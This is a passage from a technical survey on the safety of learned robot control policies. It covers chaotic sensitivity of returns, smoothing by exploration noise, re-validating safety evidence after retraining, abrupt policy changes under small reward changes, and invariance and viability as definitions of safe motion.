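Wang and colleagues show that no better exponent holds in general, using the example of a system that doubles its state at each step until it reaches −1 or 1. With γ = 0.99 and a cost equal to the distance from 0, a run that starts at exactly 0 has a total cost of 0, while one that starts at 0.001 has a total cost of about 91. A run that starts at 0.000001 reaches 1 only ten steps later, and its total cost is still about 83.

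Wang and colleagues treated the logistic map's multiplier m as the policy's parameter and plotted the return against it to see roughness over a range of values, not just at one point. The curve became more jagged as γ approached 1, and it fluctuated violently even within very small intervals of m.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem sets an upper limit on how rough the return can be, but a chaotic loop's return may be smoother than that. Wang and colleagues note that with a constant cost the return is perfectly smooth whatever the machine does. The bound is tight only if diverging trajectories keep receiving different rewards. In Pointmass they mostly don't, because the reward is the same everywhere inside the target. Dreamer V3's exponent there is above the threshold, but the return may be much less rough than the bound allows.

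The result also requires an infinite run. If a run has a fixed length and the physics is differentiable, Wang and colleagues point out that the return is smooth. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Rudd-Jones and colleagues calculate a limit on how steeply the return of a run of T steps can change with the starting state. If each step can multiply a gap by K, that limit is proportional to

((γK)^T − 1) / (γK − 1)

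An exponent of 0.1614 implies that K is at least 1.175. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the limit exceeds 10⁶⁵. The return is then mathematically smooth, but possibly only at a scale far too fine for any training program or engineer to detect. Rahn and colleagues found the abrupt changes in runs of at most 1,000 steps.

Direct tests support the link with chaos, though mostly for untrained policies. Wang and colleagues took random parameters for three simulated machines, varied them slightly and estimated the Hölder exponent from how quickly the variance of the return shrank as the variations became smaller. For an inverted pendulum, their non-chaotic example, the exponent was 0.99, which indicates an almost exactly smooth return. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum well known for chaos, it was 0.43, even with γ at only 0.9. The Hopper's return was almost a straight line over the tested interval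 at γ = 0.8 and completely jagged at γ = 0.99.

These are measurements of where training starts. The finished policy might lie somewhere smoother, and in later experiments with the Hopper it did.

### Why training works anyway

If the return has no slope to follow, it is puzzling that training programs find good policies. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes their success to the noise they add for exploration. During training, the policy usually draws its action from a bell curve centered on its current estimate of the best action. The program therefore improves the average return over many nearby actions, and averaging smooths out the return's fine detail.

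Averaging over the noise smooths the return in the same way that heat spreads along a metal bar, where sharp differences in temperature disappear long before broad ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the averaged objective obeys the heat equation, with the variance of the noise taking the place of time. Averaging therefore removes the jaggedness but keeps the broad slope towards better policies. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces a ripple of wavelength 0.05 in the return by a factor of several hundred million, while a ripple of wavelength 1 keeps 95% of its height.

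The amount of noise matters. Wang and colleagues trained the Hopper to stand at each of four noise levels, with five seeds per level. Standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.005 left the objective too jagged and 5 blurred it too much. With a suitable level, training moved the Hopper's policy from a jagged region of the parameter space to a smooth one, where the robot's motion was stable.

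Averaging over noise can also hide a good solution. A simulated drone with two propellers must learn to give both the same thrust, or it flips over and falls. The good policies form such a narrow spike in the return that averaging almost erases it. When Wang and colleagues started training from the optimal policy, performance dropped after the first round and never recovered. They stress that this drone is not chaotic, so a sharp peak in the return is not by itself a sign of chaos.

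How the algorithms estimate the return may also be part of the explanation. Many of them train a second network to do this, and *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that this network's objective is always smooth in its own parameters, unlike the policy's objective, which can be fractal.

Smoothing explains why a training run succeeds, but it does not ensure that two runs produce the same policy, because the noise varies with the random seed. Developers also tend to switch the noise off at the end because they want a deterministic controller, and Wang and colleagues show that reducing it brings the roughness back. When the noise is close to zero, a small perturbation can send training towards a completely different policy.

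### Frozen policies and later updates

A manufacturer that ships one frozen policy and never changes it can rightly reply that its tests apply to that policy, whatever other seeds might have produced. Variation between runs can even help, because the manufacturer can choose among the resulting policies. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* describes training the peg-insertion policy with several seeds, testing each policy in simulation with noise added to its actions, and keeping the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot.

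Clary and colleagues explain that the highest score in a group is partly luck, and that a more variable policy has a better chance of a lucky score. The manufacturer should therefore test the chosen policy again and discard the score that led to its selection.

The reply fails when the manufacturer changes the policy, which it may do to fix a fault, add a task or adapt to a replacement motor. Hussing and colleagues argue that run-to-run divergence makes the cycle of reward design, debugging and safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement may come from the new run rather than the intended change. If an engineer adjusts the reward to stop a robot stumbling, retrains it and sees fewer stumbles, the cause could be the new reward or the new run.

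The new policy also makes it uncertain how far the old test results still apply. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a milder version of this problem, in which a self-driving car that has driven safely in one city through autumn and winter must now drive there in spring and summer. Its earlier record does not automatically count as evidence of safety in the new seasons. But if an assessor has good reason to believe that a failure in any given situation is no more likely than before, a statistical method can use the earlier record to reduce the amount of new driving needed.

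That method covers a change in the car's surroundings. After retraining, the belief it depends on is much harder to defend because the controller itself has changed. A higher average return would not establish that belief, since Rahn and colleagues found policies with equal averages but very different rates of sudden failure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also warns that a net gain can hide failures in cases the previous version handled correctly.

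Under recent proposals for safety assurance, a retrained component needs new evidence, though some proposals give more detail than others. These are researchers' recommendations, not legal requirements.

- *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats retraining as a change that can invalidate existing evidence. It proposes a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, that developers keep up to date by comparing each version with the one before.
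- *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) would require an impact analysis after every safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. A change to core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation of the whole system.
- *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also includes change impact analysis. It bases its stage after deployment on ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving that it describes as emphasising monitoring in service, and applies the framework to a learned driving system from the company Wayve.

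Run-to-run divergence makes it hard to distinguish minor changes from major ones. An engineer would naturally call it a minor change to retrain the same network on the same task with the same reward, and Hussing and colleagues' three cheetahs differed by no more than that. For learned policies, the extent of testing should depend on how much the behaviour has changed, and the size of the edit to the training program is a poor guide to that. A developer could estimate the change by comparing the old and new policies' actions in the states they visit, as Hussing and colleagues do when they compare runs.

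Even a small technical adjustment can invalidate an earlier check. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a change to the statistics that set the scale of a robot's actions. Suppose an output of 1 used to mean a torque of 10 newton-metres and now means 12. A safety limit of 0.5 on the output used to cap the torque at 5 newton-metres, but now it allows 6. The paper proposes recording which version of each component a check covered and marking the check as out of date when that version changes.

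Some safety evidence can remain valid after the policy changes if it concerns a different component. A *safety filter*, or shield, overrides the policy's action when that action would lead out of the safe set. If its model of the machine is correct, it works regardless of how the policy was trained. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested what happens when the machine changes and the shield does not. Collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high, because the shield's model was still based on the old braking distance. Correcting the shield's parameters removed the collisions throughout the tested range. Fine-tuning or retraining the policy then improved its performance in some configurations and made little difference in others. The safety evidence in that experiment therefore depended on keeping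 the shield's model up to date. With weak brakes, the shield also intervened more often, which reduced task performance.

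## How a small change in the reward can change the learned behaviour

An engineer who retrains a robot to stop it stumbling usually changes the reward as well as the seed. Even if training always found the policy with the highest return, so that the seed made no difference, a very small change to the reward could still make the robot behave differently. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains why by analysing how the best policy depends on the reward.

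### Smooth values, abrupt choices

The *optimal action value* Q(s, a) is the discounted return a machine can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In each state, the best policy picks the action with the highest value. Changing the reward changes these values, so it can change which action the policy picks.

The values respond smoothly. Suppose no single step's reward changes by more than ε. The return of any given policy then changes by at most

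ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

This limit applies to every policy, including the best one, so it also applies to the optimal action values. With γ = 0.99, a value changes by at most 100 times as much as the reward does.

When a policy picks the action with the highest value, a small change in the values can abruptly change its choice. Suppose a delivery robot can pass an obstacle on the left, with a value of 10.00, or on the right, with a value of 10.01. It goes right. The designer then adjusts the reward by no more than 0.0001 per step, which can move each value by up to 0.01. If the left route gains 0.01 and the right route loses 0.01, the values swap and the robot goes left. The route can't shift gradually from right to left because the obstacle is in the way.

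This is a worst case, because an adjustment that affects both routes equally changes both values by the same amount and doesn't reverse the choice. The full 0.01 also requires that the routes never rejoin. If they rejoin after 20 steps, only those steps count, and the adjustment has to be nearly 0.0003 per step to reverse the choice. That is still tiny compared with the average reward of 0.1 per step that corresponds to a value of 10 at this discount.

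Xu proves that a policy that always picks a single action must change abruptly at any reward for which some state has two or more tied best actions. In the proof, Xu raises the value of one tied action by an arbitrarily small amount, then works backwards to a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the original by less than twice the amount. In a near-tie like the robot's, a small change in the reward is enough to switch the chosen action. Such a change does not make a clearly worse action the best one.

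Xu shows that the policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has only one best action and would still have only one under any similar reward. This condition is hard to meet for a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The left route is better if the robot is far enough to the left, and the right route is better if it is far enough to the right, so the two routes tie along a line somewhere in between. A small change in the reward normally moves this line slightly, and only robots that arrive close to it change route.

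The dividing line also makes the robot sensitive to its state, but this sensitivity isn't chaos, just as it wasn't at the balance point in Wang and colleagues' example.

Small changes in the reward may only rarely cause abrupt changes in the best policy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes the relation between rewards and best policies as mostly continuous, with sparse jumps. In the paper's simplest example, the reward is c times the robot's horizontal position, so the robot should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Halving c from 2 to 1 doesn't change the best direction, but moving it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it.

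### When a change of route is dangerous

A reversal barely lowers performance under the original reward. If the reward changes by at most ε per step, the new best policy falls short of the old one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), measured by the original reward. For the delivery robot, that is 0.02 out of about 10. If the reward covers everything that matters, either route is fine.

The danger comes from what the reward leaves out. Suppose a robot can pass a worker at two metres on the right or twenty centimetres on the left, and its reward penalises only contact. Its return barely changes when it switches to the left, so an engineer who checks only the return will not notice the switch. Such rewards exist, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a simple collision penalty scores a near-collision the same as safer driving.

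Leaving something out of the reward can be harmful even when the learned behaviour doesn't change abruptly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

One remedy is to add the missing quantity to the reward, though this works only for hazards that the designer has thought of. Xu shows that an arbitrarily small extra reward is enough to settle an exact tie. However, the resulting gap is also tiny, and the next adjustment may reverse it. A larger penalty gives more protection. If passing close to the worker lowers the value of that route by 1, reversing the choice takes a reward change of about 0.005 per step, a hundred times what it takes to cancel the original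 gap of 0.01.

### Softening the jump with randomness

*Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities multiplied by a factor α, called the temperature. The entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value including the bonuses from later steps, rather than always taking the action with the highest value.

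Suppose the two routes again have values of 10.00 and 10.01, and the adjustment swaps them. The last column shows the drawback, using a separate choice between two routes whose values differ by 0.3.

| Temperature α | Chance of going right before the change | Chance of going right after it | Chance of taking a route worth 0.3 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | practically 0 |
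| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.43 |

Xu proves that a reward change of ε shifts the action probabilities by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)), measured as total variation distance. For two routes, that distance is the change in the chance of going right. At a temperature of α = 0.1 the limit is 0.05, and the example almost reaches it. A higher temperature lowers the limit but makes the robot take clearly worse routes more often.

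A policy can respond smoothly to a change in the reward and still be unsafe. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot passes close to the worker about half the time both before and after the change. The jump also returns if the developer makes the deployed robot always take its most probable action, because that action switches from right to left.

Xu's result also assumes that the policy can give every action its own probability. Many robot policies, including those that Hussing and colleagues trained, instead draw each command from a single bell curve. One bell curve can't favour both left and right while avoiding the obstacle in the middle. Soft Actor-Critic uses an entropy bonus but commonly has such policies, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

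### Evidence from robots and vehicles

Xu's applications all concern language models. In a controlled experiment, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models, for safety, human values and general prompts. Xu then slightly modified only the safety reward model and trained a second version, and the results shifted considerably across a range of safety and human-values tests. This is weak evidence for a jump, because Xu trained only one model with each version of the rewards, and two runs with identical rewards can also differ.

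There is little direct evidence on how small reward changes affect the learned behaviour of robots and vehicles. To test this directly, researchers would train policies with several random seeds on each of many slightly different reward functions, then check whether behaviour varies more between reward functions than between seeds. The closest studies had other aims, and each covers only part of such a test.

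Very different behaviours do seem to earn nearly equal rewards in some cases. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 learned policies for simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than three-quarters of the standard reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, earned comparable rewards.

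*Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closest to measuring a threshold. Its simulated car merges into traffic and is penalised for jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. The study trained a policy for each penalty weight and tested it on about 19,000 merges. There were no collisions at weights up to 0.00075, but above that the collision rate rose with the weight. The rise looks gradual rather than sudden. The choice most like the delivery robot's, whether to merge ahead of the other vehicle or behind it, hardly changed. Zero collisions in 19,000 merges is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 6,000, so the threshold may be less sharp than it appears.

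A simulated drone in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed a steeper change. The experiment used five fixed weights on a safety cost, which was scaled so that any value above 1 broke the limit. The cost fell from 16.52 at the second weight to 2.47 at the third, while the task reward fell from 0.86 to 0.55. The fourth weight brought the cost to zero and the reward to 0.47. Five settings are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope, but a designer who chose the second weight instead of the third would get a drone that behaves very differently.

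The clearest driving example of a small reward change reversing the better choice is whether to make a trip or stay parked, although it rests on arithmetic rather than on trained policies. Suppose a completed trip gives a reward of 10, staying parked gives 0, and a crash gives a penalty of C. A car that completes 90.5% of its trips and crashes on the rest gets an average reward of 9.05 − 0.095C, which is positive until C reaches about 95. Raising the penalty from 94 to 97 therefore makes staying parked better than driving. For a beginner that crashes on half its trips, the threshold is only 10.

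Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a collision penalty that suits a skilled policy can teach an unskilled one not to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns of the same outcome when the weight on the desired speed is too small.

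Published rewards had the opposite problem. Knox and colleagues could analyse nine of them, and seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of the rewards came from a racing video game.

A training set-up can also make the values themselves change abruptly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car a randomly chosen collision-penalty coefficient as an input to its policy. A collision ended the car's run only if the coefficient was at least 0.5. A car with a coefficient of 0.49 could crash and keep collecting rewards, while one with 0.50 lost all the rewards that would have followed. Xu's smoothness result doesn't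 cover this case, because the coefficient affects both the reward at each step and when a run ends.

Other results suggest that behaviour often changes gradually. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) also gave a driving policy its reward weights as inputs, and they describe the result as a continuous family of driving styles. They used aggressive, normal and cautious settings of this policy to control the traffic around five other driving systems. All five scored lower with each step towards cautious traffic, but three settings are too few to rule out jumps between them. A neural network's output also varies continuously with its inputs, so one network trained across many rewards may smooth over jumps that separately trained policies would show.

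*Driving is a Game* (2025) tested a driving planner with different reward weights and found only a minor effect on its performance, whereas removing whole reward terms made it noticeably worse. The minor effect of the weights on performance doesn't rule out larger changes in behaviour, because the planner could switch between two nearly tied routes without much effect on its score.

### Tuning by trial and error

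The way designers choose the weights partly determines how close real designs come to such thresholds. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed their published driving rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned in this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning. Such tuning may also leave the reward near a threshold, because a designer who raises a penalty only until the crashes stop is likely to finish just past one, where a small later change could bring the crashes back.

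Language models now do some reward design. In one run described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. The eight rewards were different designs, so this range is little evidence of how much small changes matter. Later rounds of revision mainly adjusted coefficients and brought diminishing returns, which suggests that many small changes have little effect on performance.

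Other methods adjust the weights during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) does this for a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot and also demonstrates learning to walk in the real world. But automatic adjustment can itself make the weight jump. A common approach in safe reinforcement learning picks the penalty weight w that minimises w(d − c), where c is the policy's average safety cost and d is the limit. For a fixed policy this expression is linear in w, so the best weight is zero while the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value once the cost exceeds it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this switching occurs even when the cost estimates are exact. An entropy bonus can smooth the switching if the policy adapts fully to each new weight, but not while the policy stays fixed. The paper adds a quadratic term to the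 objective so that the weight changes continuously with the cost.

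## The case that unpredictable motion can still be safe

Dreamer V3's Walker stood for almost all of its average run, even though it had the highest Lyapunov exponent of the seven tasks. Control engineers commonly consider a machine safe if it stays within a set of safe states, which they can establish without forecasting its exact path. For example, a walking robot could vary the timing of every step unpredictably and never fall.

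The researchers who come closest to stating this view mostly wrote before Young and Pugeault, and none were responding to them, so one has to piece the argument together from how these researchers define safety.

### Safety without forecasts

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the definition of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it for programs in 1977. Roughly, safety means that bad things don't happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. For physical machines, Ames and colleagues count convergence to a resting point as an example of liveness and invariance as an example of safety. They call a closed-loop system safe with respect to a set of states if the set is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it.

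A test for this dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo found a condition that involves only the edge of the set. Let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If h has a nonzero slope everywhere on the edge, then

the set is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

The motion must never point outwards at the edge of the safe region. This condition doesn't limit how fast two trajectories separate inside the region, so it doesn't involve the Lyapunov exponent λ.

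A set of states can also be stable even when the paths inside it are unstable. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats safety as invariance, which means that a machine that starts in the set stays in it, but adds that engineers often also want the machine to return if it is knocked slightly out. A chaotic attractor can have this property, in which case the machine returns to the same region after a small push but not to the path it would have followed.

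Young and Pugeault apply a broader standard, calling a policy robust only if both its performance and its behaviour stay consistent under noise. A robot that never falls but walks differently each time would meet the control theorists' standard but not this one. The two groups therefore disagree partly about which property a safety-critical machine needs.

### A chaotic system that never leaves its limits

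The logistic map with a multiplier of 3.9 is both chaotic and safe:

x(t+1) = 3.9 · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

Suppose x is a vehicle's position across its lane, with the left edge at 0 and the right edge at 1. The vehicle moves in jumps, so it could cross an edge from anywhere in the lane, and a proof of safety has to cover every position.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.975, so no step can land above 0.975. It decreases on both sides of that peak, so its smallest value over the interval from 0.095 to 0.975 is at one of the two ends. It is about 0.335 at x = 0.095 and about 0.09506 at x = 0.975, both above 0.095. Every step that starts in the interval therefore ends in it, so a vehicle that starts there never reaches either edge.

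Its path is still unpredictable. Iterating the map on a computer gives a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.5 per step. Two copies that start at 0.3000 and 0.3001 are at about 0.61 and 0.37 after fourteen steps. The exponent is a numerical estimate, but the proof of safety doesn't use it and is exact.

The proof also holds under small disturbances. Suppose a gust shifts the vehicle by up to 0.009 after each step, ninety times the difference between the two starting positions. A similar calculation shows that the interval from 0.052 to 0.984 is then invariant. The gusts completely change the path but can't push the vehicle out of its lane. Gusts of up to 0.03 could push it out, because the highest point would then be 1.005.

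With a multiplier of 4, positions below 0.05 counted as a crash, and one copy crashed on its fourth step. With a multiplier of 3.9 and the same threshold, a vehicle that starts in the interval never crashes, because the lower multiplier keeps it below 0.975 and only positions above about 0.987 lead to a crash on the next step. The exponent is also lower at 3.9, but that isn't why the vehicle avoids crashing.

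### Reliable convergence to the wrong place

Predictable motion can also be unsafe. Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards its charging dock and covers half the remaining distance at each step. The difference between any two runs also halves at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Someone then leaves a pallet half a metre in front of the dock, and none of the robot's sensors can detect it. A robot that starts four metres from the dock hits the pallet on its third step, and one that starts farther away hits it a little later. The robot crashes on every run, even though an observer could forecast the collision to the centimetre.

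Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, point out that a legged robot with a stable gait can still fall if it steps into a gap it didn't anticipate. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross eight gaps in a row, each 14 to 20 centimetres wide. When they restricted it to walking, trotting or bounding, it could not learn to cross with a high success rate. The successful policy trotted up to the gaps and switched to jumping with all four feet together.

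A system can therefore be dangerous without a positive Lyapunov exponent, as the warehouse robot is, or safe with one, as the vehicle in its lane is.

### Walking as the avoidance of falls

Research on legged robots often starts from this distinction. *Modular Safety-Critical Control of Legged Robots* (2023) describes safe walking as a problem of *viability* instead of stability. A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it avoids a fall forever. The *viability kernel* is the set of all such states, and a robot outside it will eventually fall whatever it does.

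In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) compute the viability kernel for a simple running model, an 80-kilogram point mass on a springy leg. The model's state at the top of each hop is the share of its energy that is in height instead of forward speed. The only action is the angle at which the leg lands. If the share is at least 0.675, some landing angle keeps the model within the kernel. Below that, it can only hop lower and lower until it falls.

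The model can run in many ways and stay within the kernel. It could repeat the same hop forever, but Heim and Spröwitz note that this isn't strictly necessary for covering a given distance, since "a policy which hops erratically can also reach the end-goal". They come close to saying that unpredictable motion can be safe, but only in passing, and they don't test an erratic policy.

A robot in a viable state can avoid failure, but only if its policy chooses the right actions. *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees* (2020) calls the viability kernel a "weak" invariant set because some trajectories that start inside it may leave. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), Heim and Spröwitz show that a policy avoids falling from every viable state only if it always picks actions that lead to another viable state.

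The more safe actions a machine has, the more erratically it can behave without failing. If a hopping robot could land its leg safely at any angle between 10 and 25 degrees, a policy that varied the angle irregularly between 12 and 23 would still be safe. If exactly one angle were safe at each height, only one policy would work, and *Beyond Basins of Attraction* warns that such a policy could be very sensitive to uncertainty. Mechanical design affects the range of safe actions. Heim and Spröwitz compared two leg designs with the same set of viable heights and found that the one with a jointed leg had many more safe combinations of height and angle.

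Shafiee and colleagues note that when a robot's stride varies a lot on flat ground, its legs are more likely to get in each other's way and make it trip. When their robot switched to jumping, its stride length became more regular, which they think made unsafe footholds easier to anticipate. On unevenly spaced gaps, though, regular steps are dangerous, and the robot has to vary its stride.

Studies of human walking are loosely comparable. Researchers fit "divergence exponents" to recordings of a person's gait to measure how quickly similar moments drift apart. A 2013 review, cited in *The long-term divergence exponent...* (Terrier, 2026), found that the exponent fitted over several strides had poor predictive validity as a measure of stability. The exponent fitted over the first stride or less did better, and in one simulated walker it rose before falls became more frequent. These exponents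 are slopes fitted to noisy motion, so they are not the same quantity as λ, but the findings suggest that the growth of a stumble within one stride matters more for falling than how far two paths have drifted apart several strides later.

### Weather and climate

A statistical version of the argument applies to machines that nobody can prove will never fail. An engineer might not know when a chaotic robot will fall but still know how often it does. Similarly, forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but they can say that July will be warmer than January.

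The logistic map with a multiplier of 4 shows how individual paths can be unpredictable while frequencies are not. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives an exact formula for its path:

x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ · π · θ)

The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and encodes the starting point. Each step doubles it, and only the fractional part of the result matters. Any error in θ also doubles, which is why the exponent is ln 2. But for almost every starting point, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many steps. The value of x is below 0.05 when the fractional part is within 0.072 of 0 or 1, so about 14% of all steps are crashes under the earlier threshold. This long-run frequency is the same for almost every start, even though measuring the start to four decimal places is not enough to predict whether step 100 will be a crash.

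Stable frequencies make risk measurable, but the risk may still be high. Because these frequencies are averages, they can't rule out the worst run, which is Young and Pugeault's concern. Only an invariant set can do that. The old frequencies may also no longer hold when a robot moves from carpet to wet tile.

### What remains to be shown for learned policies

A few lines of arithmetic established an invariant set for the vehicle in its lane, but nobody has found one for most learned policies. Although chaotic motion stays in a bounded region by definition, that region may extend beyond the safe set.

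This gap is serious in a chaotic system because a trajectory typically comes close to every state in its attractor sooner or later. If even a small part of the attractor is unsafe, the machine will almost certainly get there. For example, if the multiplier is 4 and only values below one millionth count as a crash, the same formula gives a crash about once every 1,600 steps on average, and a test of 100 steps would usually miss it. Good results over a thousand steps, such as the standing Walker's, are therefore weak evidence that the robot would stay upright for a month.

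Calculating the viability kernel would at least show which states a policy must avoid, but this is practical only for small systems. Heim and Spröwitz used a grid of 800 by 800 points for a system with a one-dimensional state and a one-dimensional action. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, they report that the general problem is intractable and that more efficient approximations reach about six to ten dimensions, while the Walker has 18. Patil, Dingwell and Cusumano (2022) identified the kernel of a walking model in *Viability, task switching, and fall avoidance of the simplest dynamic walker*, but only for the simplest such model.

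Engineers often calculate the viability kernel of a simplified model instead, which can be misleading. Shafiee and colleagues used a pendulum model to estimate how close their robot was to falling, then checked the estimate by pushing the simulated robot sideways. At trotting speeds above 1.2 metres per second, the pendulum model indicated a growing risk of falling, but the robot withstood stronger pushes. They add that for a full robot it may be impossible to check whether a given state is viable.

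Training alone doesn't ensure that a policy stays in the safe set. Vernade and colleagues point out that the standard objective in reinforcement learning doesn't include constraints, so a designer has to express them as costs. A policy that earns a high return may have learned to stay in the safe set, or it may just not have left it yet. The argument that unpredictable motion can be safe is therefore logically sound, but most of the policies in dispute haven't been shown to be safe. The case for their safety depends on methods for verifying a particular policy or overriding its unsafe actions, and on the records of robots in use.

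### People nearby

A robot that never falls may still endanger people who can't predict what it will do next. Vernade and colleagues equate safety with satisfying constraints, but they also say that a central aim of control is behaviour that is both predictable and safe.

An instrument can predict a chaotic robot's limb positions much further ahead than a bystander can. Suppose a person judges the robot's joint angles to within 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, and needs to know them to within 0.5 radians. At Dreamer V3's exponent on Walker Walk, the prediction horizon is ln(10)/0.1614, or about 14 steps. This is roughly a third of a second, barely longer than human reaction time. At PPO's exponent on Walker Stand, the horizon would be almost seven seconds.

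People need to know roughly where a robot is going and how fast, but rarely its joint angles. Two robots that walk out of step can still follow the same route at the same speed. A maximal Lyapunov exponent calculated from all 18 state variables doesn't distinguish that case from one in which the robots walk off in different directions. The distance between the robots after two or three seconds would be a more useful measure for bystanders.

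Unpredictability at that level can make an otherwise safe policy unsafe. Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor, and a tiny difference in the robot's state determines whether it passes on the left or the right. Either route is clear if the pedestrian stands still. But pedestrians usually step aside, and one who guesses wrong steps into the robot's path. A proof of invariance that treated the pedestrian as a fixed obstacle would not rule out this collision. The designer could extend the proof to every way the pedestrian might move, which would probably require the robot to slow down and keep a wider distance, or could make the robot commit to one side early enough for the pedestrian to see which.

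## Does divergence lead to falls and failures on real robots?

Chaotic motion can stay within safe limits, so how dangerous it is depends on how often it ends in a fall, a collision or a failed task. Researchers have mostly measured divergence in simulation, usually without counting falls, and they seldom measure it in hardware tests, where they do count failures.

### Simulated falls and lost rewards

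The clearest causal link comes from Young and Pugeault's Walker Walk runs, in which some small displacements of the starting state sharply reduced the return. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the displacements caused the reductions. But they did not count falls. The reward depends on posture, height and speed, so a low return could come from a fall, a long stumble or slow walking.

A less sensitive policy would not necessarily fail less often. In a chaotic loop, a tiny displacement works much like drawing a new starting state at random. If one start in twenty leads to a bad run, tiny displacements will turn some good runs bad and some bad runs good, but about one in twenty will still be bad. Sensitivity makes it hard to predict which runs will fail, but how many fail depends on which situations the policy can't handle.

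A real robot's sensors err at every step. To imitate this, Young and Pugeault added Gaussian noise to every observation and raised its standard deviation σ from 0 to 1. They tested ordinary Dreamer V3 policies and policies from a modified version of the algorithm that penalises divergence, all trained without noise. Under noise, the modified version earned more reward on four of the six tasks and about the same on the other two.

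| Task | λ, ordinary version | λ, modified version | Return of the modified version under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | higher |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | higher |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | about the same |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | higher |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | higher |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | about the same |

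The tasks with the largest drop in λ didn't gain the most, though they should have if divergence caused the losses. On Walker Stand, λ fell by 61% without a clear benefit, while on Cartpole Swingup, λ rose and the policy still performed better under noise. With only three seeds per task, chance could explain some of the mismatch. Or the modified training may have helped for some reason other than lower divergence.

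Much of the noise was far larger than a typical sensor error. Young and Pugeault's example for Walker Stand uses σ = 0.5, which for an angle in radians would mean a typical error of 29 degrees. A policy that acts on such readings will choose bad torques whether or not its closed loop is chaotic. In a chaotic loop, an error of 0.0001 is enough to put the robot on a different path, so any further loss as σ grows probably has another cause.

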